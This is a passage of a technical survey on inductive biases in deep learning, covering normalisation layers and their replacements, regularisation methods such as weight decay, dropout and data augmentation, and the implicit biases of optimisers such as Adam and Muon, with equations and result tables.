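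De and Smith tested whether this is what makes very deep networks trainable by removing the normalisation and multiplying each branch by a learned number $\alpha$, a method they call SkipInit. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, and $d$ is the number of blocks.

| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| No normalisation, $\alpha$ starts at 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
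| No normalisation, $\alpha$ starts at $1/\sqrt d$ | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| No normalisation, $\alpha$ starts at 1 | 93.0 | failed | failed |
| No normalisation, block output divided by $\sqrt2$ | 92.4 | 88.9 | failed |

Dividing by $\sqrt2$ keeps the signal at a constant size but leaves the branch and the input equally strong, and training failed at 1,000 layers. Besides a constant signal size, networks this deep needed blocks that started near the identity. SkipInit achieved this as well as normalisation did, using a single number per block. Its training losses were similar to those of batch normalisation, but its test accuracy was slightly lower, so normalisation also helps generalisation a little.

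### Why normalisation helps

Ioffe and Szegedy gave a different explanation in 2015. The distribution of a layer's inputs changes whenever the weights of the layers below it change. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that normalisation speeds up training by reducing it. As evidence, they showed that the inputs to a typical unit in a small digit-recognition network were much more stable with batch normalisation.

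Batch normalisation cut the number of training steps an ImageNet network needed to reach 72.2% accuracy from 31 million to 13.3 million. Raising the learning rate fivefold and making other changes, such as removing dropout, cut it further to 2.1 million.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalisation helps training by keeping each layer's inputs stable. After each batch normalisation layer in a VGG network, they added random noise whose mean and variance changed at every step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised one and much better than the unnormalised one. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all.

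They also measured the shift by its effect on learning. For each layer, they compared the gradient before and after updating all the layers below. If normalisation reduced the shift, the two gradients should have been more alike in normalised networks, but they were about as different as in unnormalised networks, or more so. A 25-layer network with no non-linear functions trained far better with normalisation, even though its two gradients were nearly uncorrelated and the unnormalised version had almost no shift.

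Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalisation makes the loss smoother. With batch normalisation, the loss varied less along the direction of the gradient, and the gradient changed much less after each step, by almost a factor of 100 early in training. This makes larger steps safe. Other ways of rescaling the signals smoothed the loss and improved training about as much, even though they increased the shift in the distributions.

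De and Smith doubt that larger steps are the main benefit of normalisation, at least in residual networks. When they trained with small batches, the best learning rates with and without normalisation were similar, and both were far below the largest stable rate, yet the normalised networks were still more accurate. A bias towards the identity cannot explain why normalisation helps VGG, which has no residual connections, so their account and the smoothness account may apply to different networks. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers a third explanation, based on scale invariance: training benefits from adjusting the length and direction of the weights separately.

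Engineers adopted batch normalisation because it improved results, but the theory behind it turned out to be largely wrong. A design choice can be a useful bias even if the person who made it was wrong about why it works.

### Networks without normalisation

SkipInit showed that residual networks can train without normalisation, but it did less well with large batches. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) introduced NFNets, convolutional networks that later matched vision transformers. They rely on adaptive gradient clipping, which shrinks a unit's gradient when it is too large relative to the unit's weights. This limits how far the weights can move relative to their size, which scale invariance helps control in normalised networks. The best NFNet reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet without extra data, a record at the time, and 89.2% after pretraining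 on 300 million images.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, found a replacement for transformers by plotting the outputs of trained layer normalisation layers against their inputs. In the deeper layers, the points formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of them were on its nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashed the few extreme values. They replaced each normalisation layer with a function of this shape, Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

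$$\text{DyT}(x)=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ is one learned number for the whole layer. The function acts on each number separately and computes no averages. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared many S-shaped functions and got the best results from Derf. Derf replaces $\tanh(\alpha x)$ with $\text{erf}(\alpha x+s)$, where $s$ is learned and erf is a rescaled form of the cumulative normal distribution.

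| Model and measure | Normalised | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, base size, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 82.3 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| Vision Transformer, large size, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 83.1 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters, training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 | – |
| LLaMA, 70 billion parameters, training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 | – |
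| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 76.2 | 68.9 | – |

Transformers can do without normalisation layers, but DyT was a poor substitute for batch normalisation in ResNet-50. DyT also depends on its own design choices. When Zhu and colleagues kept $\alpha$ and removed the tanh, training diverged. During training, $\alpha$ closely followed one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so the network learned a rough normalisation. For the language models, Zhu and colleagues also had to add a learned multiplier after the first layer and tune the starting value of $\alpha$. In attention blocks, the best starting value was 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

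Human choices also shaped the search for Derf. Chen and colleagues first found by experiment that a replacement for normalisation should be centred near zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs, and always rising or always falling. Shifting a function's output by 2, for instance, made training fail. They then built candidates from familiar formulas and kept those with all four properties.

Both replacements fitted the training data slightly less well than normalisation did, even where they scored better on test data. Chen and colleagues conclude that the fixed functions limit overfitting. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found that whether this constraint helps depends on the amount of data. In a 64-million-parameter GPT-2-style model trained on a million tokens, DyT cut the validation loss from 9.38 to 6.82. With 118 million tokens, it raised the loss from 3.63 to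 4.31. In the small-data case, 49% of the inputs to DyT fell on the flat ends of its curve, compared with 23% in the large-data case. Two of six Llama-style runs with DyT failed to train.

Verma's models were trained on fewer than two distinct tokens per parameter and for only 5,000 steps, whereas Zhu and colleagues' LLaMA models were trained on between 3 and 29 tokens per parameter. DyT's penalty with more data may come partly from short training or an untuned $\alpha$, but the results are still a reason not to treat DyT as a neutral replacement for normalisation.

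Engineers can also start training with normalisation and remove it later. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, gradually turned the normalisation layers inside small language models into fixed multipliers during training. The final loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher. The last normalisation layer, just before the output, was harder to remove. Without it, a model that already gives the right token the highest score can lower its loss by scaling up all its output scores, and the scores grew rapidly until the researchers added a penalty to hold their scale. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports removing all 25 normalisation layers from a trained model of GPT-2 size, with further training, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. The trained model hardly needs normalisation, so normalisation must mainly affect how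 training reaches that model.

In each of these cases, the designers replaced normalisation with another choice, whether a small starting multiplier, a clipping rule, an S-shaped function or a schedule for phasing normalisation out. The replacement can still change the bias. For example, unlike layer normalisation, DyT lets the size of a token's vector affect the output.

### Where language models place normalisation

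Transformers combine normalisation $N$ with residual connections in three main ways:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{post-norm:}\quad & y = N(x+f(x))\\ \text{pre-norm:}\quad & y = x+f(N(x))\\ \text{peri-norm:}\quad & y = x+N(f(N(x)))\end{aligned}$$

The original transformer used post-norm, where gradients have to pass through every normalisation layer and can fade in deep networks. Pre-norm keeps the path for $x$ free of normalisation, and *SpanNorm* (2026) attributes its adoption in GPT-3 and most later language models to the resulting stability. But the running sum of branch outputs keeps growing, so each new layer changes it proportionally less. De and Smith found the same effect in residual blocks at the start of training.

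Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, found that the growth gets worse as pre-norm models train, because nothing limits the size of a branch's output. Peri-norm limits that size and, unlike pre-norm, makes the last weight matrix in each branch scale-invariant. The team trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, using five random seeds for each design. Average scores on five benchmarks were 45.5% for post-norm, 53.7% for pre-norm and 56.6% for peri-norm.

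Post-norm may work better than that result suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares it with pre-norm across hundreds of training configurations at up to 134 million parameters. Pre-norm improved faster with size, but one extrapolation of the fitted curves has post-norm overtaking it in larger models. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, November 2026) reports a post-norm method that limits signal variance throughout training. It outperformed the leading alternatives in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

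Pre-norm with RMS normalisation is still common in new models, including the Laguna models described in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 as peri-norm models. Labels vary, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) classes OLMo 2 as post-norm. OLMo 2 normalises each branch's output before adding it to the running sum, so $x$ itself reaches the addition unnormalised.

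Many models also normalise the queries and keys inside attention, which prevents attention scores from growing simply because the weights have grown. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives training stability as the reason for doing this. It is often unclear how much query-key normalisation helps on its own. OLMo 2's developers added it and moved the normalisation layers at the same time, and Raschka points out in *qk norm* that their results do not show how much each change contributed. The developers of *EMO* (2026) replaced the layer placement used in an earlier OLMo model with pre-norm, dropped query-key normalisation, and got a lower training loss.

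Some designers have begun to let training adjust the residual connection itself. In an ordinary pre-norm transformer, a layer receives the sum of the embedding and all earlier branch outputs, each with a fixed weight of 1. Attention Residuals, a 2026 design by the Kimi Team that *Depth Memory* (2026) describes, replaces this with a weighted average:

$$\mathbf{a}_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

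Here $\mathbf{v}_0$ is the embedding and the other $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ sum to 1 and are computed by attention with one learned query per layer, so a layer can draw mainly on a much earlier one. Training now sets these weights, which designers used to fix at 1, but people still chose the attention formula that produces them.

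## Regularisation and data augmentation

A regulariser is a penalty or training procedure that engineers add to favour some solutions over others. They mostly use regularisers to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits details of its training examples that new examples do not share. The most common regularisers are weight decay, dropout, early stopping and data augmentation.

### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

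Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose every weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the weights given the data $D$ is proportional to $p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$, so

$$-\log p(w\mid D) = -\log p(D\mid w) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

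The first term on the right is the usual loss, summed over the training examples. Minimising the penalised loss therefore finds the most probable weights under a prior with variance $\sigma^2 = 1/(2\lambda)$, so a larger penalty means a narrower prior.

Training programs usually average the loss over the $n$ examples instead of summing it, which makes the variance $1/(2n\lambda)$. With 50,000 examples and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the variance is 0.02. Collecting ten times as much data while keeping the same $\lambda$ makes the variance ten times smaller, whereas a true prior would not depend on the amount of data.

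Giving all weights the same variance is also an assumption. Wilson blames this assumption for a textbook result in which Bayesian model comparison favours polynomials of intermediate order. With a prior under which higher powers tend to have smaller coefficients, the comparison could have favoured a polynomial of any order. Penalties can also express more specific knowledge. Wilson suggests nudging a fully connected network towards convolution by penalising the weights that a convolutional network would lack and the differences between weights that it would share.

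### Where the match weakens

A Gaussian prior with equal variances makes every direction of the weights equally likely. In a normalised layer, only that direction matters, so the prior does not favour any function over another. The penalised loss also has no minimum, because shrinking the weights always reduces the penalty without changing the predictions.

Weight decay affects a network with batch or weight normalisation through the effective learning rate. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that the penalty has no regularising effect of its own in these networks. In experiments in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs without weight decay, but with weight decay it stayed roughly constant within each stage of training. This difference explained nearly all of the improvement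 that weight decay produced on test data.

The optimiser can also break the match. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient, like the rest, by the typical size of the weight's recent gradients, so a weight with large gradients shrinks less than its prior implies. *Adaptive L2 Regularization in Person Re-Identification* (2020) credits Loshchilov and a colleague with pointing out that the penalty and weight decay are not equivalent, and with separating the two. Their optimiser, AdamW, first takes a gradient step and then shrinks the weights:

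$$\theta' = \theta_t - \gamma\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta' - \gamma\lambda\,\theta_t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, and $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are running averages of the gradient and its square. All weights now shrink by the same proportion, but this does not restore the Gaussian prior. When the two steps balance, the gradient of the loss is about $-\lambda\sqrt{\hat v}\,\theta$. This corresponds to a prior variance of $1/(\lambda\sqrt{\hat v})$, which depends on the gradients and therefore on the data.

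Wang and Aitchison proposed a different interpretation of weight decay, which Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. Under AdamW, the weights are a running average of past updates, and weight decay sets how far back the average reaches. From the equations above, the average reaches back about $1/(\gamma\lambda)$ steps, or 10,000 steps for a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1.

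### Dropout

At each training step, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability $p$ and divides the surviving outputs by $1-p$, which keeps each unit's average output unchanged. After training, all units stay on. Dropout is meant to stop units from becoming useful only in combination with particular others.

In a linear model with squared error, we can calculate the average effect of dropping inputs. If $m_i$ is 1 for a surviving input and 0 for a dropped one, then

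$$E\left[\left(y-\sum_i \frac{m_i w_i x_i}{1-p}\right)^2\right] = \left(y-\sum_i w_i x_i\right)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$$

The last term is the penalty. Suppose two inputs are always 1 and $p$ is 0.5. Weights of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but the penalty is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Dropout therefore favours spreading weight over inputs that carry the same information. Weight decay does the same here, but dropout scales the penalty by the size of the inputs, so it adds little penalty for a large weight on an input that is usually zero, such as the count of a rare but informative word in a text classifier.

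### Early stopping

In early stopping, an engineer sets some examples aside, measures the error on them during training, and keeps the weights that gave the lowest error. This favours solutions that gradient descent reaches quickly.

In linear regression, the preference has an exact form. Let $s$ be the variance of the inputs along one of their principal directions. Starting from zero with learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent on half the mean squared error covers a fraction $1-(1-\eta s)^t$ of the distance to the best-fitting coefficient in $t$ steps. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $t=20$, it covers 88% of the distance when $s=1$, but only 18% when $s=0.1$. Ali and colleagues showed that stopping there gives the same weights as training to the end with a quadratic penalty whose strength in each direction is

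$$\frac{s}{(1-\eta s)^{-t}-1}$$

This is 0.14 for the high-variance direction and 0.45 for the other. Early stopping therefore favours directions in which the training inputs vary a lot, and this preference fades as training continues.

### Data augmentation

Engineers can apply weight decay and dropout without knowing what the data represent. To use data augmentation, they have to decide which changes to an input should leave the answer the same. Each time the program uses an example $x$ with label $y$, it applies a random change $T$ and keeps the label. Training then minimises the average of

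$$E_T\left[\ell\big(f(Tx),\,y\big)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. This favours functions that give the same output for $x$ and $Tx$, but doesn't rule out others.

Mirroring is usually a good choice for photographs of animals. A cat facing left is still a cat when it faces right, and both views are common, so the mirrored copy is a realistic new example that needs no further labelling.

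With printed text, mirroring can create wrong labels. In many typefaces, a mirrored "b" looks exactly like a "d", and a mirrored "p" like a "q". If the program mirrors half the images, the shape "b" is labelled "b" half the time and "d" the other half. No network can then learn to tell "b" from "d" or "p" from "q", so its expected accuracy on these four letters is at most 50%. Suppose accuracy was 85% on every letter before mirroring, and the extra examples raise it to 98% on the other 22. Average accuracy would rise to nearly 91%, and an engineer who checked only the average would keep the mirroring.

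Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that augmentation can improve average accuracy while reducing accuracy for some categories. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) describes their ImageNet experiments, in which cropping and random colour changes made accuracy depend more on the category. A likely reason is that the same augmentations are applied to all thousand categories. Colour hardly matters for recognising a chair, but it helps to distinguish a lemon from an orange. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) presents a training method that narrowed the range of accuracies across categories on five datasets.

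Augmentation also has a practical advantage. In *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*, Hernández-García and König (2019) compared networks of different designs trained on different amounts of data. Augmentation alone carried over easily from one case to another, whereas weight decay and dropout needed new settings each time. This makes sense if the symmetries that augmentation relies on, such as a mirrored cat still being a cat, do not depend on the size of the network.

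### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much regularisers matter. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small Inception network, which is convolutional, reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 9.8% on the test images, about chance level. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about 1.3 million random labels. Networks also fitted images of pure noise.

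Regularisers did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of them. On CIFAR-10, however, a small version of AlexNet (the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest) failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues then restored the true labels and removed the regularisers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The ImageNet network in the first row also used dropout.

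| Regularisers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and weight decay | 89.05 | 77.84 |
| Augmentation only | 89.31 | 72.95 |
| Weight decay only | 86.03 | 67.18 |
| None | 85.75 | 59.80 |

Zhang et al. (2017) concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. On CIFAR-10, removing it lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by only 3.3 points. Without regularisers, a fully connected network with about as many parameters reached 52.4%, about 33 points below the convolutional network, so the choice of architecture mattered about ten times as much. On ImageNet, removing the regularisers lowered accuracy by 18 points and nearly doubled the error rate. Augmentation alone recovered 13 of those points. The claim that regularisers are unnecessary is fair if it means that a network can do far better than chance without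 them, but they made a large difference to accuracy on ImageNet, the harder task.

Zhang and colleagues also found that early stopping could have raised the unregularised ImageNet network's accuracy to 63.2%, but they saw no benefit on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figure is biased upwards because they used the test images to choose when to stop training.

The networks' ability to fit random labels also posed a problem for learning theory. Classical guarantees limit the gap between training and test error using a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the class can fit random labels. It is close to its maximum for these networks, so the guarantee barely limits the gap. Zhang and colleagues wrote that no one had found a precise measure by which such networks are simple.

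Zhang, Bengio and colleagues largely kept this view in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), though they noted progress on tighter guarantees and on biases that come from the optimiser. They also proposed that a good measure should distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels. Wilson replies that bounds based on prior weight meet this requirement. For handwritten digits, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a useful bound with the true labels and a useless one with noisy labels.

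The experimental result has held up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of the theory, takes it to mean that guarantees based only on the architecture are usually too weak. Sterkenburg and colleagues give a simple reason why classical guarantees cannot explain good predictions from a network that fits noisy data perfectly. If noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong 10% of the time, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training and test error, however much data it has. Researchers still dispute why simple functions suit real data.

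### Estimating a hidden penalty

Dropout and early stopping add no penalty to the loss, so their preferences are hard to read off in a deep network. In May 2026, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues proposed a way to measure them in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. They treat the trained weights as if they minimised the loss $\mathcal L$ plus an unknown penalty $\mathcal R$. At a minimum, the two gradients must cancel:

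$$-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta) = \nabla\mathcal R(\theta)$$

The researcher can compute the left side from the trained network and its data, then propose a form for $\mathcal R$ and find the strength that fits best. Suppose the proposed penalty is $\lambda\theta^2$, and training ended with a weight at 2, where the slope of the loss is −0.4. Then $0.4 = 2\lambda\times2$, so $\lambda$ is 0.1. A real network gives one such equation for each weight, so the researcher can judge the proposed form by how well a single $\lambda$ fits them all.

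Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on networks trained with known penalties on squared and absolute weights. It recovered both penalties accurately at moderate strengths, but less well when they were very weak or very strong. They then applied it to early stopping in a linear regression with ten inputs. The predicted penalty has 55 unknown numbers and one training run gives only ten equations, so they combined runs on ten separate datasets to recover it. They also estimated a simpler penalty from a single run, and training to the end with that penalty produced the same weights as early stopping.

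Dropout was harder to describe. They trained handwritten-digit classifiers with different depths, widths and dropout rates, and proposed a plain weight-decay penalty, which explained only a small part of the gradient. Retraining with the estimated penalty in place of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance. A single $\lambda$ for all weights does not capture the dependence on the inputs derived above for linear models. A more detailed penalty might fit better, but a person would have to propose its form.

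### One pass or many in language models

Whether a language model needs regularisation depends on how often it trains on the same text. Most large models have gone through their training text about once, which leaves little opportunity to memorise it. Dropout rates have fallen accordingly. Hinton and colleagues used a rate of 0.5 when they introduced the method in 2012, GPT-2 used 0.1, and none is reported for LLaMA.

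Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested this trend in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models, which predict the next word. The Pythia models had 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Models without dropout had lower loss and did better on grammar and question answering. Higher dropout rates did more harm, and using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than using none. When they fine-tuned BERT for two or three passes over much smaller datasets, they turned dropout back on.

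The best weight decay is different when text is scarce and computing is plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same 200 million tokens many times over. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of passes. With stronger weight decay, loss fell steadily as the models grew. The table compares their best weight decay values with those Han and colleagues found for models trained on much more text per parameter.

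| Parameters | Training text | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 200 million tokens, 16 passes | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 200 million tokens, 16 passes | 1.6 |
| 1.4 billion | 200 million tokens, 8 passes | 3.2 |
| 0.5 to 4 billion | 20 tokens per parameter | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 1 billion | 140 tokens per parameter | 0.1 |

At the learning rate Kim and colleagues used for the largest model, a weight decay of 3.2 shortens the running average described earlier from 10,000 steps to about 310. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same trend. Its 30-million-parameter model needed a weight decay of up to 1.6 when its text was repeated many times.

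The best weight decay also depends on how engineers will use the model. Kim and colleagues got lower loss by averaging the predictions of several models than by training one very large model. Large groups did best when each member was trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than was best for a single model, perhaps because averaging helps more when members overfit in different ways. Han and colleagues found that, for the model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the best pretraining weight decay was 0.1 when they evaluated the model before fine-tuning, but 0.3 when they evaluated it after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

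A poor choice of weight decay can mislead researchers who compare designs. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked words, beat ordinary next-word models when text is repeated. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this on 100 million tokens with a weight decay of 0.1, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the next-word model 3.88. Strong weight decay reduced these losses to 3.48 and 3.42. Neither design clearly won, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, but most of the original gap had come from the weak weight decay.

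Xu and colleagues found that masking still helped a little as augmentation. Training next-word models on both clean text and text with random words hidden reduced the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) argues for more selective methods, because overfitting to repeated text affects some tokens much more than others.

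People set the old default weight decay of 0.1, and later teams copied it. Kim and colleagues trace it to the 2020 paper on GPT-3. To find their own values, Kim and colleagues used a search program that changed one setting at a time until no change helped. Xu and colleagues had a program try every combination on a grid, and Han and colleagues compared values from a list. All three teams used held-out text or task scores to select the best value, so the data largely determined the strength of the bias. The researchers decided to vary weight decay, and they chose the values to try and the score to optimise.

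## Optimisers

Like the initial weights, the optimiser affects which of many perfect fits training reaches. For instance, a plain linear model, $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, fits the earlier training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5, whenever $w_1+2w_2=5$.

With squared error, the gradient is the error multiplied by the inputs. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights in the direction (1, 2), and from zero it reaches 1 and 2. Sign descent uses only the sign of each derivative, so it moves both weights equally and reaches 5/3 for both if its steps are small enough. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest derivative and reaches 0 and 2.5.

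| Optimiser | Start | Final weights | Prediction for input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Sign descent | 0, 0 | 1.67, 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | 0, 0 | 0, 2.5 | 0 |
| Gradient descent | 3, 0 | 3.4, 0.8 | 3.4 |

In the last row, the model's initial prediction is 3, and gradient descent adds 0.4 times (1, 2) to the weights to raise it to the target of 5. All four solutions have zero training error. The preference for one over another is an implicit bias because it comes from the optimiser rather than from a term in the loss.

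### Smallest weights and largest margins

In linear regression, each step of gradient descent adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a combination of those inputs. If they reach a perfect fit, any other perfect fit differs from it by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, and adding that vector makes the weight vector longer. Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and from any other start it finds the perfect fit nearest to that start. Stochastic gradient descent also adds only combinations of training inputs, so from the same start it finds the same fit if it reaches a perfect one.

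Classification works differently because the usual loss never reaches zero. If a straight boundary can separate two categories, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction affects the predicted category. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after $t$ steps the weights are

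$$\mathbf{w}(t)=\hat{\mathbf{w}}\log t+\boldsymbol\rho(t), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{w}}=\arg\min_{\mathbf{w}}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 \ \text{ such that } \ y_n\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_n\ge1 \ \text{ for all } n$$

where $y_n$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the category, and $\boldsymbol\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ gives the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example. Unlike in regression, the starting point makes no difference to the final direction.

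The margin matters because the loss on a correctly classified example falls exponentially with its score, $y_n\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_n$. An example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times as much weight in the gradient as one with a score of 20. Late in training, the direction of the boundary therefore depends almost entirely on the examples nearest to it.

The weights approach their final direction very slowly. The loss falls as $1/t$, but the distance to that direction falls only as $1/\log t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss shrinks about a thousandfold while the distance only halves. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why more training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors.

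Lyu and Li extended the theorem to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. *Position*, a 2026 paper on how to do machine learning research, reports that Lyu and Li also saw margins keep growing in networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR.

### Adam, Shampoo and Muon as choices of norm

The differences between optimisers have a common form, which Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, use to classify them. At each step, the optimiser picks the change $\Delta\mathbf{w}$ that minimises

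$$\mathbf{g}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{w}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient. The first term predicts how the loss will change and the second penalises large steps. The result depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring a step's size.

| What the norm measures | Direction of the step | Related optimisers |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | $-\mathbf{g}$ | Gradient descent |
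| Largest change to any single weight | $-\text{sign}(\mathbf{g})$ | Adam |
| Most that the change to a weight matrix can stretch an input | $-UV^\top$ | Shampoo, Muon |

If Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square cover only the current step, its formula reduces to $g/\sqrt{g^2}$, which is the sign of $g$. Shampoo multiplies each layer's gradient matrix on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. If it uses only the current gradient $G$, the step becomes $UV^\top$, where $G=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition. This decomposition splits the gradient into perpendicular directions whose strengths are the singular values in $\Sigma$, and the step sets every strength to 1. Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, applies nearly the same step to a running average of gradients.

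Suppose the gradient matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its strength is 3 for inputs that rise together and 1 for inputs that move in opposite directions. Gradient descent keeps this 3-to-1 ratio in its update. Sign descent replaces all four entries with 1, which gives strengths of 2 and 0, so that step changes nothing in the second direction. Muon updates both directions equally.

The correspondence is exact only without running averages, and Bernstein and Newhouse think the role of averaging may still be an open problem. But the bias towards large margins seems to remain when averages are used. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that both optimisers favour large margins when the learning rate decays. The margin is relative to the size of the weights, which is measured by the largest weight for Adam and by how much each matrix can stretch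 its input for Muon.

The choice of measure can change a prediction. If the only training example is (1, 2), a positive example, gradient descent learns weights in the direction (1, 2) and sign descent learns weights in the direction (1, 1). For the input (3, −2), the first gives a score of −1 and the second a score of 1, so the two classifiers predict different categories. Sign descent also depends on the choice of axes, which is why the earlier theorem on rotated data does not cover Adam.

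These theorems describe the end of very long training on data that the model can classify perfectly. A language model trained for a single pass over its text never reaches that point.

### Flat minima and gradient noise

An older explanation of why deep networks generalise is that training finds flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise better, because weights that need less precision have a shorter description. Small batches make the gradient noisy, which could push the weights out of narrow minima. Researchers had also found that stochastic gradient descent generalised better than gradient descent on the whole training set.

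Foret and colleagues turned the idea into an optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation, in 2021. At each step it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$\mathbf{w}\leftarrow\mathbf{w}-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L\left(\mathbf{w}+\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(\mathbf{w})}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(\mathbf{w})\rVert}\right)$$

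This takes two gradient computations per step, so its designers gave up speed to get a different solution.

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that flatness depends on how the network is parameterised. For example, a model that multiplies its input by $uv$, with the loss $(uv-1)^2$, computes the same function with weights $u=v=1$ as with $u=10$, $v=0.1$. The largest curvature at a minimum is $2(u^2+v^2)$, which is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. Similarly, one can multiply one layer of a ReLU network by ten and divide the next by ten without changing the function. Comparing flatness therefore means little unless the measure corrects for scale, as some later versions of sharpness-aware minimisation do.

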